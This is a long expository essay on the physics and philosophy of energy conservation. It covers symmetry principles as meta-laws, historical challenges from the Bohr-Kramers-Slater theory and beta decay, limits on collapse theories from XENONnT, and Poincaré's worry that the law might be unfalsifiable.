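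Lange proves that of any two stable sets, one must contain the other. Suppose instead that, of two stable sets $A$ and $B$, $t$ belongs only to $A$ and $s$ only to $B$. Consider what would have happened had at least one of $s$ and $t$ been false, which is consistent with either set alone. Since $A$ is stable, $t$ would still have been true, so $s$ would have been false. But since $B$ is stable, $s$ would still have been true, which is a contradiction. Stable sets are therefore nested, and Lange takes a smaller set to have a stronger kind of necessity, because its members would still have been true under more suppositions. If conservation laws are constraints, they belong with Newton's second law in a smaller set than the one that includes the force laws.

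For meta-laws, the suppositions can also be about what the laws are. A law that sent everything in one direction would contradict the symmetry principles, so supposing such a law does not count against their stability. The supposition that force is proportional to velocity is logically consistent with the conservation laws, since energy would stay constant in such a world if it contained only a single undisturbed particle. This supposition therefore counts against the stability of the conservation laws.

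### Which symmetry explains?

Sheldon Smith objected in 2008 that the same conservation law can come from different symmetries. Shi (2025), in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-Laws?*, sets out the example, which one can picture as a bob that is free to swing in every direction. Let $q_1$ be its displacement to the east and $q_2$ its displacement to the north, in units that make its mass and the strength of the restoring force equal to 1. The usual Lagrangian is

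$$L = \tfrac12\left(\dot q_1^2 + \dot q_2^2 - q_1^2 - q_2^2\right)$$

It has rotational symmetry, which gives conservation of angular momentum. But a different Lagrangian gives the same equations of motion:

$$\tilde L = \dot q_1\dot q_2 - q_1q_2$$

Rotation changes this one, but a squeeze, which multiplies $q_1$ by some factor and divides $q_2$ by the same factor, leaves it unchanged. Smith argued that angular momentum conservation therefore need not come from rotational symmetry.

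Shi replies that the two Lagrangians define momentum differently, and that converting one into the other requires imaginary numbers. Shi argues that if they describe the same system, the squeeze is really a rotation, and if they describe different systems, the quantity that the squeeze conserves is not angular momentum. This reply seems doubtful. Putting the squeeze into Noether's expression gives $q_1\dot q_2 - q_2\dot q_1$, which is the ordinary angular momentum of the bob. The squeeze also does not look like a rotation, because it turns a circular orbit into an ellipse.

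Lange could give a better defence. The squeeze works only because the restoring force is proportional to distance. Squeezing a planet's orbit generally produces a path that is not possible under gravity, whereas rotating the orbit always produces one that is. Rotational symmetry holds for every force that points towards a fixed centre and depends only on distance, and all such forces conserve angular momentum. The squeeze is more like the symmetry behind $G$ for the damped pendulum, which belonged to one system and did not extend to whatever disturbed it.

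Shi's own, stronger objection is that "symmetry" can mean two things here. It can mean a symmetry of the action, which implies a conservation law. But by the two-way result, the conservation law also implies the symmetry, so any change that removes one also removes the other. The world where force is proportional to velocity is not a counterexample, because its law does not come from an action. "Symmetry" can also mean a symmetry of the equations of motion. That symmetry survives in the imagined world, but it does not imply that energy stays constant, as the friction example showed.

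The anticlockwise force makes the same point without friction. It is the same at all times, yet every lap adds energy. Lange's derivation excludes it by assuming that each fundamental force has a potential energy $V$, so that for a body moving along a line

$$m\ddot q = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial q}$$

With that assumption, he can answer Shi. If this equation is the same at all times, $V$ can change only by an amount that is the same everywhere. This amount does not affect the motion, so one can leave it out, and energy stays constant. But the argument depends heavily on the assumption about potential energy. To be sure that an unknown force would conserve energy, one needs to know both that it would be the same at all times and that it would have a potential, or at least come from an action. Lange makes the second condition explicit when he says that conservation laws are constraints if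 both the symmetries and the framework of dynamics would have stayed the same.

### Doing without meta-laws

Brown and Peter Holland trace both symmetries and conservation laws to the equations of motion. Lange replies that they are right if the symmetries are coincidences. But the equations for known forces imply nothing about what other forces would have been like, so if physics includes a claim about those other forces, it includes more than the equations of motion. Shi notes that Brown has since offered practical reasons for physicists' habit of starting from symmetries, and that these reasons do not require symmetries to be more fundamental.

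Humeans, named after David Hume, deny that laws force anything to happen. Most of them accept David Lewis's version of this view, in which laws are the general statements in the summary of everything that ever happens that best combines simplicity with information. Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, argues from this position that symmetry principles are general facts about which situations behave alike, not claims about laws. For example, Galileo pointed out that people below deck on a smoothly moving ship cannot tell that it is moving, and one can know this without knowing the laws of motion. Physicists expect new theories to keep the old symmetries because experiments already support those general facts.

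This is a good account of how people learn about symmetries. Hicks also explains why people hold laws fixed when they imagine other circumstances. A law supports many other beliefs, so giving it up would mean giving those up too, and a sensible reasoner changes as little as possible. Hicks objects that Lange, by contrast, treats claims about what would have happened as basic, and so can only judge by intuition whether a symmetry is a meta-law.

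*Symmetries as Humean Metalaws* (Duguid 2022) gives a Humean account of symmetries as patterns in the laws. On this account, the laws are the best summary of events, and the meta-laws are the best summary of the laws. The principle that laws are the same at all places is simple and informative enough to be a meta-law. The claim that no law contains a quantity raised to the ninety-seventh power may be true, but it is too uninformative. Hicks proposes including symmetries in the summary of events, but Duguid doubts they belong there because they add little to a list of laws that already have them. Both cite an article in which Wigner wrote that symmetry principles "are formulated in terms of the events themselves" and, a few paragraphs later, that they apply to laws and not to events.

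A different objection starts from the way physicists write symmetries down. Hirèche, Linnemann and Michels (2023), in *Are all laws of nature created equal?*, let $U$ stand for the change that the laws produce in a system over some time, and $T$ for a symmetry such as a rotation. The symmetry holds if it makes no difference which comes first:

$$UT = TU$$

In this equation, $U$ and $T$ both act on states of the system, so the symmetry does not seem to be at a higher level than the law. The same equation can be written as $U = T^{-1}UT$, where $T$ appears to act on the law itself. So whether symmetries look like meta-laws depends on the notation. Hirèche and colleagues add that in Noether's theorem the Lagrangian defines the conserved energy, so energy conservation is as much a statement about laws as the symmetry is.

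They find better support in physics for the simpler idea that some laws are more necessary than others. One of their examples is the equation $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{B}=0$, which rules out isolated magnetic poles. They argue that this equation helps define what a magnetic field is, while other equations describe how fields respond to whatever charges happen to be present. This simpler idea would be enough for the question of interference. If energy conservation is more necessary than the force laws, an unknown force would have to obey it, whether or not a symmetry principle governs energy conservation in turn.

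Steven French and Juha Saatsi argued in 2018 that citing a symmetry explains a result by showing how the result would have differed if the symmetry had. The pendulum under drifting gravity illustrates this, because the energy it gains depends on how fast gravity changes. This kind of explanation needs no meta-laws. It doesn't settle whether symmetries are more fundamental than conservation laws, because one can equally work out the drift in gravity from the change in energy.

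### Forces that nobody has examined

Physicists often reason as if energy conservation were a constraint. Planck wrote in 1887 that if somebody discovered an entirely new phenomenon, energy conservation would at once supply a law for it. Between 1900 and 1910, physicists were reluctant to conclude that radioactivity violated energy conservation, although they had no trusted theory of the forces involved. Lange points out that this reasoning makes sense only for someone who thinks energy conservation may be a constraint. To someone sure it could only be a coincidence, the fact that gravity and electricity conserve energy would be no evidence that a new force does, just as the size of the other families on a block is no evidence of the size of the family on the corner.

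All the known forces would conserve energy whether conservation was a constraint or a coincidence, so the evidence so far is compatible with both. Each new force found to conserve energy favours a constraint a little, because only a constraint guarantees that result. How much it does so depends on how likely a force would be to conserve energy without a constraint. If the chance were one half, four independent forces would all conserve energy only one time in 16, but if it were nine-tenths, they would do so about two times in three. Nobody knows the right figure, and Lange does not claim that the agreement among known forces makes a coincidence unlikely. Physicists once used similar reasoning to wrongly extend mirror symmetry to the weak nuclear force.

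This uncertainty matters less for a clock than it might seem, because unforeseen disturbances rarely involve unexamined forces. Elbows, cats and draughts all act on the bob through electrical forces and gravity. Lange notes that even if energy conservation is a coincidence, tests of it in some cases support it in other cases that involve the same forces. An unexpected disturbance of this kind would therefore still have to supply the missing 0.058 joules. An undiscovered force would have to bring that energy from outside only if energy conservation is a constraint. If it is a coincidence, such a force might drive the bob into the side of the case without drawing energy from anywhere.

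## Three proposals to give up exact energy conservation

Nobody has found a force that creates energy from nothing, but leading physicists have proposed that energy conservation is not exact. In 1924 Niels Bohr and two colleagues suggested that it holds only on average when atoms exchange energy with light. A few years later Bohr was willing to give it up inside the atomic nucleus as well. Since the 1980s, physicists have developed theories of quantum measurement in which all matter very slowly gains energy. Experiments settled the first two cases in favour of exact conservation and have ruled out some versions of the third.

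### Light and atoms

Albert Einstein proposed in 1905 that light comes in separate packets, now called photons, each with an energy $h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency of the light and $h$ is Planck's constant. Few physicists believed in photons at first, because waves explained so well how beams of light reinforce and cancel each other. Then, in the early 1920s, Arthur Compton found that X-rays have a longer wavelength after they scatter off electrons. The increase was what one would expect if a photon had collided with an electron and given up some of its energy.

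Klein (1970), in *The First Phase of the Bohr-Einstein Dialogue*, concludes that Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater were willing to abandon exact conservation because Bohr still wanted to do without photons. If photons exist, an atom can absorb one only if something else has lost that much energy by emitting it. The Bohr-Kramers-Slater theory drops this requirement. In it, an atom with energy to spare is surrounded by a "virtual" field of waves, which gives each distant atom some chance of jumping to a higher energy even if the first atom has lost nothing. Gains and losses balance over many jumps, because atoms that can absorb energy also send out waves that weaken the field.

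Such a failure would go unnoticed in a steam engine. If each of a million jumps added or removed one photon's worth of energy at random, the typical imbalance would be a thousand photons' worth (the square root of a million), or 0.1% of the energy exchanged. With more jumps the percentage would shrink, but the imbalance itself would keep growing. Erwin Schrödinger, who liked the theory, pointed out that the energy of an isolated system would eventually wander arbitrarily far from its starting value. Einstein objected that a mirrored box full of light, floating in empty space, would jitter more and more violently.

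Slater had wanted to keep both photons and exact conservation, and later said that Bohr and Kramers had put statistical conservation into the theory "quite against my better judgment". According to *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*, Bohr wrote to Slater in 1926 that he had a bad conscience about it.

Testing the theory required observing single collisions. Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger did this in Berlin with two counters placed side by side. *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (Bonolis, 2011) describes the apparatus. A beam of X-rays passed through hydrogen in the first counter, which responded when an X-ray knocked an electron loose. Some of the scattered X-rays then passed through a thin aluminium window into the second counter. A moving strip of film recorded the signals from both counters, and Bothe and Geiger looked for pairs within a thousandth of a second of each other. If photons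 exist, each collision produces a scattered photon and a recoiling electron together. In the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater, the two events are independent, so pairs would occur only by chance.

The encyclopedia entry *Bothe, Walther Wilhelm Georg* gives the coincidence rate as one in eleven. The rate was well below one because the counters missed many particles, but it matched what their layout and sensitivity implied, as Bothe explained in his 1954 Nobel lecture, *The Coincidence Method*. Bothe and Geiger estimated that chance would produce so many coincidences only once in 400,000 times.

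Compton and Alfred Simon tested directions instead of timing. In a cloud chamber, a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets that one can photograph. A photon leaves no trail, but it may knock loose a second electron farther on, and the start of that electron's track shows which way the photon went. If energy and momentum balance in each collision, the angles obey

$$\tan\tfrac12\phi = \frac{1}{(1+\alpha)\tan\theta}$$

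where $\phi$ is the angle through which the photon turns, $\theta$ is the electron's angle on the other side of the beam, and $\alpha$ is the photon's original energy divided by the electron's rest energy $mc^2$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the photon turns through 90 degrees, the electron must leave at 40 degrees. Compton and Simon's summary, which Sen (2022), in *Von Neumann's book, the Compton-Simon experiment and the collapse hypothesis*, quotes, reports that 38 of their last 850 photographs showed both tracks. In 18 of the 38, the photon's direction was within 20 degrees of the prediction, about four times as many as they would have expected if the directions were unrelated. They put the odds of such agreement by accident at about 1 in 250, and attributed the other 20 to stray X-rays and radioactivity.

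The two experiments showed that the photon and the electron appear together and in roughly matching directions, which was enough to refute a theory that predicted no connection between them. Neither experiment measured the energy of both particles, so they did not show that energy balances exactly.

In 1926 Bothe tested a case in which photons should produce no coincidences. He put a source of X-rays between two counters that absorbed nearly every X-ray that reached them. A photon can go only one way, whereas a spreading virtual wave could set off both counters. He found no systematic coincidences. Compton's report to a 1927 conference, which appears in *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, drew attention to the contrast with the first experiment, which did find coincidences. The contrast makes the evidence much stronger, because neither a fault that created false coincidences nor one that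 hid real ones would explain both results.

The question came up again in 1936, when the American physicist Robert Shankland looked for the same pairs with gamma rays and found no more than chance would produce. Science News ran the headline *Atomic Physics Must Discard Conservation of Energy Law* (1936). Paul Dirac concluded that the law had to be abandoned. In *Interpretation of Shankland's Experiment*, Peierls (1936) agreed, provided that Shankland was right and no unknown form of energy was involved. By October, The Spectator (1936) reported that English, Danish and German teams had repeated the test and had all contradicted Shankland's result. W. E. Burcham and W. B. Lewis also found the coincidences again in *A repetition of the Bothe-Geiger experiment* (1936). Bothe and Heinz Maier-Leibnitz checked timing and direction in a single experiment, and in 1950 Robert Hofstadter and John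 McIntyre narrowed the time window to 15 billionths of a second.

### Beta decay

In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and turns into a different nucleus. Both nuclei have definite energies, so one would expect every electron to carry away the same energy, equal to the difference between the two. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons have a continuous range of energies up to a maximum.

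Lise Meitner thought that the electrons all started with the same energy and that some lost part of it on the way out, for instance by radiating in the strong electric field around the nucleus. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by sealing a sample of bismuth-210 in a calorimeter, a device that measures heat, with walls thick enough to stop every electron. If Meitner was right, the calorimeter would also collect the lost energy, and each decay would produce as much heat as the most energetic electrons carry. If the electrons left the nucleus with different energies, the average heat per decay would equal only the electrons' mean energy.

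The two predictions were far apart, since *Gamow-Teller Decay of the T=1 54Ni* (2010) gives the maximum as 1.05 million electronvolts and the mean as 0.39 million. (A million electronvolts is $1.6\times10^{-13}$ joules.) The measured heat matched the mean, so nearly two-thirds of the expected energy was missing. *James Chadwick* (2020) explains that Ellis and Wooster thought the law could still be saved only if gamma rays had escaped through the walls. Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann confirmed the heat measurement, and Meitner found that gamma rays did not account for the missing energy.

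Bohr took this as a sign that energy conservation fails inside nuclei. According to *Diagnosing Disagreements* (2019), he expected that moving from atomic to nuclear physics might mean sacrificing a fundamental principle. Wolfgang Pauli instead suggested a "desperate remedy" in a December 1930 letter to a meeting of experts on radioactivity. He proposed that the nucleus also emits a new particle with no electric charge and very little mass, and that the energies of this particle and the electron always add up to the same total. The new particle would pass straight through the walls of a calorimeter. Enrico Fermi later named it the neutrino.

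Pauli's proposal of a new particle to preserve energy conservation had a consequence that he thought decisive. Laurie Brown, in *The idea of the neutrino* (1978), reports that Pauli looked to the upper end of the electrons' energy range. If an electron and a neutrino share a fixed total energy, no electron can exceed that total, so the range should end sharply. If energy were conserved only on average, Pauli expected the number of electrons to tail off gradually, with no definite limit.

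In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott proposed that the electron's energy has a sharp upper limit, equal to the energy difference between the two nuclei. They noticed that this weakened Bohr's position. If no electron gets more than the full difference and most get less, then without a neutrino, energy is not conserved even on average. Pauli made a similar point at a conference that October. He added that nobody doubted that electric charge was conserved in beta decay, and he saw no reason why charge should be more fundamental than energy.

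Soon afterwards Fermi published a theory in which a neutron turns into a proton and creates an electron and a neutrino as it does so. Physicists could use it to calculate how the electron and neutrino share the energy, and it showed that the exact shape of the upper end of the electron energy spectrum depends on the neutrino's mass. At a London conference in 1934, Guido Beck and Kurt Sitte's theory, which did not conserve energy, still received as much time as Fermi's.

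Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan finally detected neutrinos in 1956, next to a nuclear reactor. Strictly, these were antineutrinos, which bismuth-210 also emits. When an antineutrino hits a proton, it produces a neutron and a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. The positron meets an electron almost at once, and the two turn into a pair of gamma rays. A few microseconds later, a cadmium nucleus captures the neutron and gives off more gamma rays. Reines and Cowan looked for these signals in that order, much as Bothe and Geiger had looked for pairs.

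### Theories in which quantum states collapse

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave that can spread over several places at once, a state called a superposition. Yet measuring the particle's position always finds it in one place. In 1932 John von Neumann wrote this into the theory as a separate rule that measurement makes the wave collapse. Sen points out that von Neumann cited Compton and Simon's experiment as evidence for the rule, but that it provided no such evidence because testing collapse requires two measurements in succession.

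In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that collapse is a physical process that happens at random, whether or not anyone is measuring. In their theory, the wave of each proton or neutron suddenly shrinks to a width $r_C$ of about $10^{-7}$ metres, at a rate $\lambda$ of about $10^{-16}$ per second, or once in 300 million years. A one-kilogram pendulum bob contains about $6\times10^{26}$ of these particles, so tens of billions of collapses occur in it every second. Because the particles are bound together, each collapse localises the whole bob.

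Localising a particle raises its energy because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a narrower wave must have a wider spread of momentum. The extra momentum is as likely to point left as right, so on average the particle's momentum does not change. But kinetic energy depends on the square of momentum, so it grows in either case. For a particle of mass $m$, the average gain in one collapse is

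$$\Delta E = \frac{3\hbar^2}{4mr_C^2}$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. For a proton this comes to $5\times10^{-28}$ joules. Multiplying by the rate of collapse and the number of particles gives about $3\times10^{-17}$ watts for the whole bob. The clock's bob needs another 0.058 joules to reach the side of its case. Even if all the energy from collapses went into its swing, instead of warming the metal, that would take about 60 million years.

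The standard theories treat the collapses as random noise that acts on matter and is not affected in return, so nothing else in the theory loses the energy that matter gains. One could try to restore the balance by treating the source of the collapses as a physical field that loses this energy.

The same noise should also make matter glow faintly in X-rays. In a later version, continuous spontaneous localization, the noise jostles particles all the time, and electric charges radiate when something accelerates them. At high photon energies $E$, the rate of emission from an atom is proportional to

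$$\frac{\lambda}{r_C^2E}\left(N_p^2 + N_e\right)$$

where $N_p$ is the number of protons and $N_e$ the number of electrons. The protons count as a square because they sit so close together that their waves reinforce each other, so the 54 protons in a xenon atom radiate as much as 2,916 separate ones. At lower energies the wavelength is comparable to the size of the atom, and the waves from the electrons partly cancel those from the protons.

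Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for this glow with a detector built to find dark matter. It holds 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon deep under Gran Sasso in Italy, where the rock blocks most cosmic rays. They analysed data from July to November 2021 and allowed for nine other sources of signals, such as radioactive impurities and neutrinos from the sun. They found no significant excess, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that $\lambda/r_C^2$ is below $3.7\times10^{-3}$ per second per square metre. This limit is about 135 times tighter than the previous best, which came from a germanium detector called the Majorana Demonstrator.

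The values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber suggested give $10^{-2}$, nearly three times the limit. This is 9.1 standard deviations from the best fit, far too many to attribute to chance. The heating of matter depends on the same ratio, so the limit also bounds how far energy conservation could fail in this kind of theory. A one-kilogram bob could gain at most about $1.1\times10^{-17}$ watts, so it would need at least 170 million years to gain 0.058 joules.

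A related theory, named after Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, attributes collapse to gravity. The more the gravitational fields of two superposed states differ, the sooner the superposition collapses. The collapse rate would be infinite unless each particle's mass were spread over some distance $R_0$. A smaller $R_0$ means faster collapse and more radiation. Penrose's reasoning suggests setting $R_0$ to the distance over which a nucleus is actually spread out, about $5\times10^{-12}$ metres in a cold germanium crystal.

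In 2021 a germanium experiment at Gran Sasso ruled out that value. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues report in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) that the detector recorded 576 events in the relevant range, compared with 506 expected from known backgrounds. By their formula, the number of extra events is $1.8\times10^{-29}$ cubic metres divided by $R_0^3$, so Penrose's value would have produced more than 140,000. The experiment showed that $R_0$ is at least $5.4\times10^{-11}$ metres, and XENONnT has since raised this lower limit to $4.5\times10^{-10}$ metres.

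Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, object to the common summary that experiments have ruled out the Diósi–Penrose theory. Penrose proposed only how long a superposition lasts, while the prediction of radiation comes from Diósi's equations for how the superposition collapses. A larger $R_0$ also remains possible, up to a limit. Aprile and colleagues cite a calculation that $R_0$ must be below roughly $10^{-7}$ metres for superpositions of objects about a hundredth of a millimetre across to collapse before a person could see them.

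The limits from both experiments assume that the noise is equally strong at all frequencies. If it were weaker at high frequencies, it could localise objects without producing many X-rays. In other variants, the noise also acts like friction, so matter does not heat up indefinitely. These versions remain viable for now, but Curceanu and colleagues rightly insist that their supporters must specify the noise and test it against other experiments. Measurements of cold atoms, tiny vibrating beams and the LISA Pathfinder spacecraft already set separate limits.

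### Energy in a single measurement

Collapse theories change the equations of quantum mechanics, but in 2021 Sean Carroll and Jackie Lodman argued that energy conservation fails even in the textbook version. An atom in an equal superposition of two states with energies $E_1$ and $E_2$ has an average energy of $\frac12(E_1+E_2)$, but measuring its energy gives either $E_1$ or $E_2$, a jump up or down. Over many repetitions the jumps cancel, so energy would be conserved only on average, as Bohr had suggested for light. *On the Status of Conservation Laws in Physics* (2019) also discusses these jumps.

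Carroll and Lodman proposed an experiment to rule out the possibility that the measuring device supplies or absorbs the difference. Two particles interact so that their spins become linked. One is in a magnetic field, where its energy depends on the direction of its spin, while the other travels far away. Measuring the distant particle's spin determines the first particle's spin, and so its energy, although the device never came near the first particle. With a strong enough field, the two possible energies can be very different.

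*Comment on "Energy Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics"* (2022) replies that the laws governing the two particles do not change with time, so the total energy is the same for every outcome. This does not seem to follow. Such laws keep the probability of each total energy fixed until someone makes a measurement. The measurement then selects one part of the wave, which can have a different average energy from the whole. *Quantum measurements need not conserve energy* (2016) proves that a textbook measurement conserves energy only if its mathematical description commutes with that of energy, meaning that the order of applying them makes no difference. Even then, the energy of a single outcome can differ from the average, as in the example of the atom with two energies.

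*Conservation Laws For Every Quantum Measurement Outcome* (2024) offers a better reply. It argues that the analysis must include the device that prepared the particle, just as the account of the pendulum must include the passer-by, because the device supplies whatever a particular outcome seems to lack. But the detailed analysis covers only the angular momentum of a particle moving on a circle. *Conservation in Every Quantum Measurement Outcome?* (2026) objects that the proposed mechanism does not establish conservation of energy.

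The energy is hard to trace even in simple models. Gisin and Zambrini Cruzeiro (2017), in *Quantum Measurements, Energy Conservation and Quantum Clocks*, study a row of linked spins in its lowest-energy state. Measuring the last spin disturbs the row, so its average energy must rise. In their detailed model the total energy stays constant, but the measuring device does not supply the increase, and the textbook rule for collapse does not always hold. Sołtan, Frączak and colleagues (2019), in *Conservation laws in quantum noninvasive measurements*, find an apparent failure of conservation even when the measurements barely disturb the system.

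The disagreement is partly about what conservation means here. If an atom in a superposition has no definite energy before the measurement, the result has no earlier value to differ from. The dispute also matters less in practice than the failure of conservation in collapse theories, where the energy of matter rises on average and the gain accumulates. The jumps that Carroll and Lodman describe instead cancel over many runs.

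### Why physicists doubted the law

Bohr had doubts about energy conservation well before 1924. Klein quotes a letter that Bohr drafted around 1919 but never sent, which called energy conservation "quite out of question" for the interaction of light with matter. Arnold Sommerfeld wrote in a leading textbook that giving up exact conservation was the mildest possible change to the wave theory of light. Einstein told a colleague that he had also tried to do without exact conservation, but found that this worked no better.

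They had some reason to think the law might be only statistical. The evidence for the law came from machines and chemical reactions that involve enormous numbers of atoms, and quantum theory had already overturned other principles that work well on that scale. Physicists had also learned that the second law of thermodynamics, by which heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones, holds only on average, and Bohr compared energy conservation in nuclei to that law.

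The alternatives also looked worse to them than they do now. Keeping exact conservation meant accepting photons in the first case and an unseen particle in the second. In 1930 most physicists believed that all matter consisted of protons and electrons, and Brown writes that the idea of another particle was "abhorrent" to them. These physicists weighed energy conservation against their other beliefs, and some of them thought it the easiest to give up.

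Experiments refuted the first proposal in little more than a year, because they could detect both the photon and the electron from a single collision. Nobody could yet detect the second particle in beta decay, so the argument depended on the electrons' energies and how well each theory explained them. Bohr withdrew his doubts in 1936, twenty years before Reines and Cowan detected the neutrino. Brown credits this change to Fermi's theory, which explained beta decay with a new particle and a new kind of interaction, and left energy conservation exact.

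## Poincaré's worry that no observation could refute energy conservation

Pauli saved energy conservation in beta decay by supposing that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy. He was right, but anyone can defend the law in the same way, whatever an experiment finds. The French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré had already raised this worry in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). He argued that energy conservation, in its most general form, reduces to the claim that "there is something which remains constant", which no experiment could refute.

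### How the law loses its content

Poincaré starts with a few bodies that nothing outside disturbs, and that attract or repel each other with forces that depend only on distance. Their energy has two parts. The kinetic energy $T$ is proportional to the squares of the velocities, and the potential energy $U$ depends only on the positions. If $T+U$ is constant, then so is any function of it, such as its square. But for the pendulum the square is

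$$\left(\tfrac12 m\dot q^2 + \tfrac12 kq^2\right)^2 = \tfrac14 m^2\dot q^4 + \tfrac12 mk\,\dot q^2q^2 + \tfrac14 k^2q^4$$

and its middle term mixes velocity with position. Only $T+U$ separates into two parts of the right kind, apart from trivial changes of unit or zero point.

In this simple case "energy" has a clear meaning, and the law could turn out to be false. A bob that starts from rest at 5 degrees must pass the middle of its arc at 0.27 metres per second. If it passed at 0.35 with nothing pushing it, energy would not be conserved. Poincaré also notes that the law excludes some motions that the older mechanics allowed but that never occur. It likewise excludes Lange's imaginary force, which adds energy on every lap.

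The trouble begins with forces that depend on velocity. Wilhelm Weber had proposed such a force between electric charges. In modern notation, and suitable units, the potential energy of two charges $e_1$ and $e_2$ at a distance $r$ is, in Weber's theory,

$$U = \frac{e_1e_2}{r}\left(1 - \frac{\dot r^2}{2c^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The second term contains the square of a velocity, just as kinetic energy does. Poincaré asks how anyone could tell which of these terms belong to $T$ and which to $U$. Without a clean separation, there is no longer a reason to call $T+U$ the energy instead of some other function of it.

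Heat, chemical energy and electrical energy make matters worse. Poincaré groups them as $Q$, so that the law becomes

$$T + U + Q = \text{constant}$$

This would cause no difficulty if $Q$ depended only on the internal state of each body. But the energy of two charged bodies depends on their charges, the distance between them and, if they move, their velocities. This energy does not belong wholly to $T$, $U$ or $Q$, which leaves only the claim that some quantity is constant.

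Poincaré then shows that this claim is nearly empty. Suppose $n$ numbers describe the state of the universe, and the laws determine how each of them changes. It follows mathematically that $n-1$ combinations of those numbers never change. Something therefore stays constant in any deterministic world, whether or not that world contains anything like energy. For example, $G$ stayed constant for the damped pendulum even though the pendulum steadily loses energy.

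Poincaré accepted that the law has a clear meaning for a limited system such as a clock. But no such system is completely isolated, and he thought the exact expression for its energy would probably depend on bodies outside it. To make the law exact, one would have to apply it to the whole universe, where it has almost no content.

Physicists now have good answers to part of this argument. Most of the $n-1$ constants are too irregular to be useful. Poincaré himself had shown that three bodies moving under gravity have no well-behaved constants beyond familiar ones such as energy and momentum. Energy is also additive. The energies of two clocks in separate rooms add up to their total energy, but the squares of those energies do not add up to the square of the total. Noether's theorem later provided another way to pick out energy, as the constant that comes from symmetry under shifts in time.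 For charged bodies, physicists assign the shared energy to the electric and magnetic fields around them, so the energy inside a boundary depends only on what is inside it, as the balance equation requires.

These answers identify which quantity to call energy once we know all its forms, but they do not stop anyone from inventing a new form whenever the total comes out wrong.

### The missing blocks

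In his *Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman compares energy to a child's 28 indestructible blocks, which the child's mother counts every evening. One day she counts only 27, then finds the missing one under the rug. Another day she counts 26 and finds two outside an open window. When she counts 30, she learns that a visiting friend has left some behind.

Then she counts 25, and the child will not let her open the toy box. She knows that the box weighed 16 ounces when all 28 blocks were in view, and that each block weighs 3 ounces, so she weighs the box. Later she notices the level of the dirty bathwater changing. The water was originally 6 inches deep, and each block raises it by a quarter of an inch. Her rule is now

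$$\text{blocks seen} + \frac{\text{weight of box} - 16\text{ oz}}{3\text{ oz}} + \frac{\text{depth of water} - 6\text{ in}}{\tfrac14\text{ in}} = 28$$

Feynman points out that energy has no counterpart to the blocks. Physicists have a formula for each form of energy, and the sum of the results stays the same as long as no energy enters or leaves. The mother could drain the bath and look for the blocks, but nobody can check the formulas by observing energy directly.

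The mother's rule can fail, even though she finds a new hiding place every time and might seem able to find one whatever happened. If she sees 25 blocks, the bathwater is at 6 inches and the box weighs 20 ounces, the rule gives one and a third blocks in the box, and the total is wrong. If she had instead said that any missing blocks were somewhere nobody could look, weigh or measure, her total would be 28 every evening, even if blocks were vanishing.

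A law may therefore have no exceptions because none occur, or because its defenders refuse to count anything as one. The hedge on the law of demand raised a similar problem. If physicists may add new forms of energy without limit, energy conservation may come to mean only that energy is constant apart from whatever is missing. If a ghost gave the clock's bob 0.020 joules, a defender could save the balance equation from refutation by saying that the ghost had lost 0.020 joules of "spectral energy".

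### Testing laws in groups

The French philosopher Édouard Le Roy went further than Poincaré. He argued that no experiment could contradict the law that a freely falling body has constant acceleration. If the acceleration varied, physicists would conclude that the body was not falling freely.

In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906), the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem agreed that physicists would blame something like air resistance, but denied that logic forces them to. They do it to avoid abandoning a theory that works very well, though one day they might have good reason to abandon it. For thousands of years it seemed certain that light travels in straight lines, and carpenters and surveyors even used light to decide what was straight. Physicists eventually gave up the principle because they were tired of explaining away how light spreads when it passes an edge.

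Duhem argued more broadly that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Something in the theory had to be wrong, but it might have been an assumption about how water acts on the projectiles.

Beta decay fits this pattern. The missing heat in Ellis and Wooster's calorimeter showed only that either energy conservation fails or something else carries away some of the energy. Bohr favoured the first answer and Pauli the second, and neither made a logical mistake. Duhem thought that such choices depend on "good sense", and it may take years to become clear which side is more sensible. Jean-Baptiste Biot kept repairing the projectile theory of light for a long time but gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although he could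 have continued without contradicting himself.

Bland, in *The constitutive and the conventional in Poincaré's conventionalism*, argues that Poincaré was not just claiming that some principles are immune to revision. That claim alone might not set energy conservation apart, if physicists can protect any hypothesis in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Poincaré* (2013), he thought that scientists could either leave a well-confirmed law open to correction or agree to make it a principle, a convention that they use to interpret further experiments. Stump (2024) adds that Poincaré allowed such conventions only for the geometry of measurement and a few principles of physics, and thought that experience should guide the choice.

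### Radium and the limits of convenience

Poincaré soon had a real case to consider, because Pierre Curie had found with a calorimeter that radium gave off considerable heat, apparently without end. In *The Value of Science*, Poincaré (1907) describes one attempt to reconcile this with energy conservation. The proposal was that unknown radiations might be streaming through space in every direction and passing unchanged through everything except radium, which took a little of their energy and gave it out again.

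Poincaré called this explanation "unverifiable and thus irrefutable", and remarked that it would account equally well for any future violation. Energy conservation would survive but would no longer be useful. It had let people work out how much energy they could count on, and in that sense "it limited us", but it would not limit anything if the supply of unknown energy were unlimited.

Poincaré concluded that an experiment can condemn a principle without contradicting it, if the principle no longer helps anyone predict new phenomena. He had already said this in his earlier book, where he denied that energy conservation is a mere tautology, because it states a real relation between the different things we call energy and so can be false.

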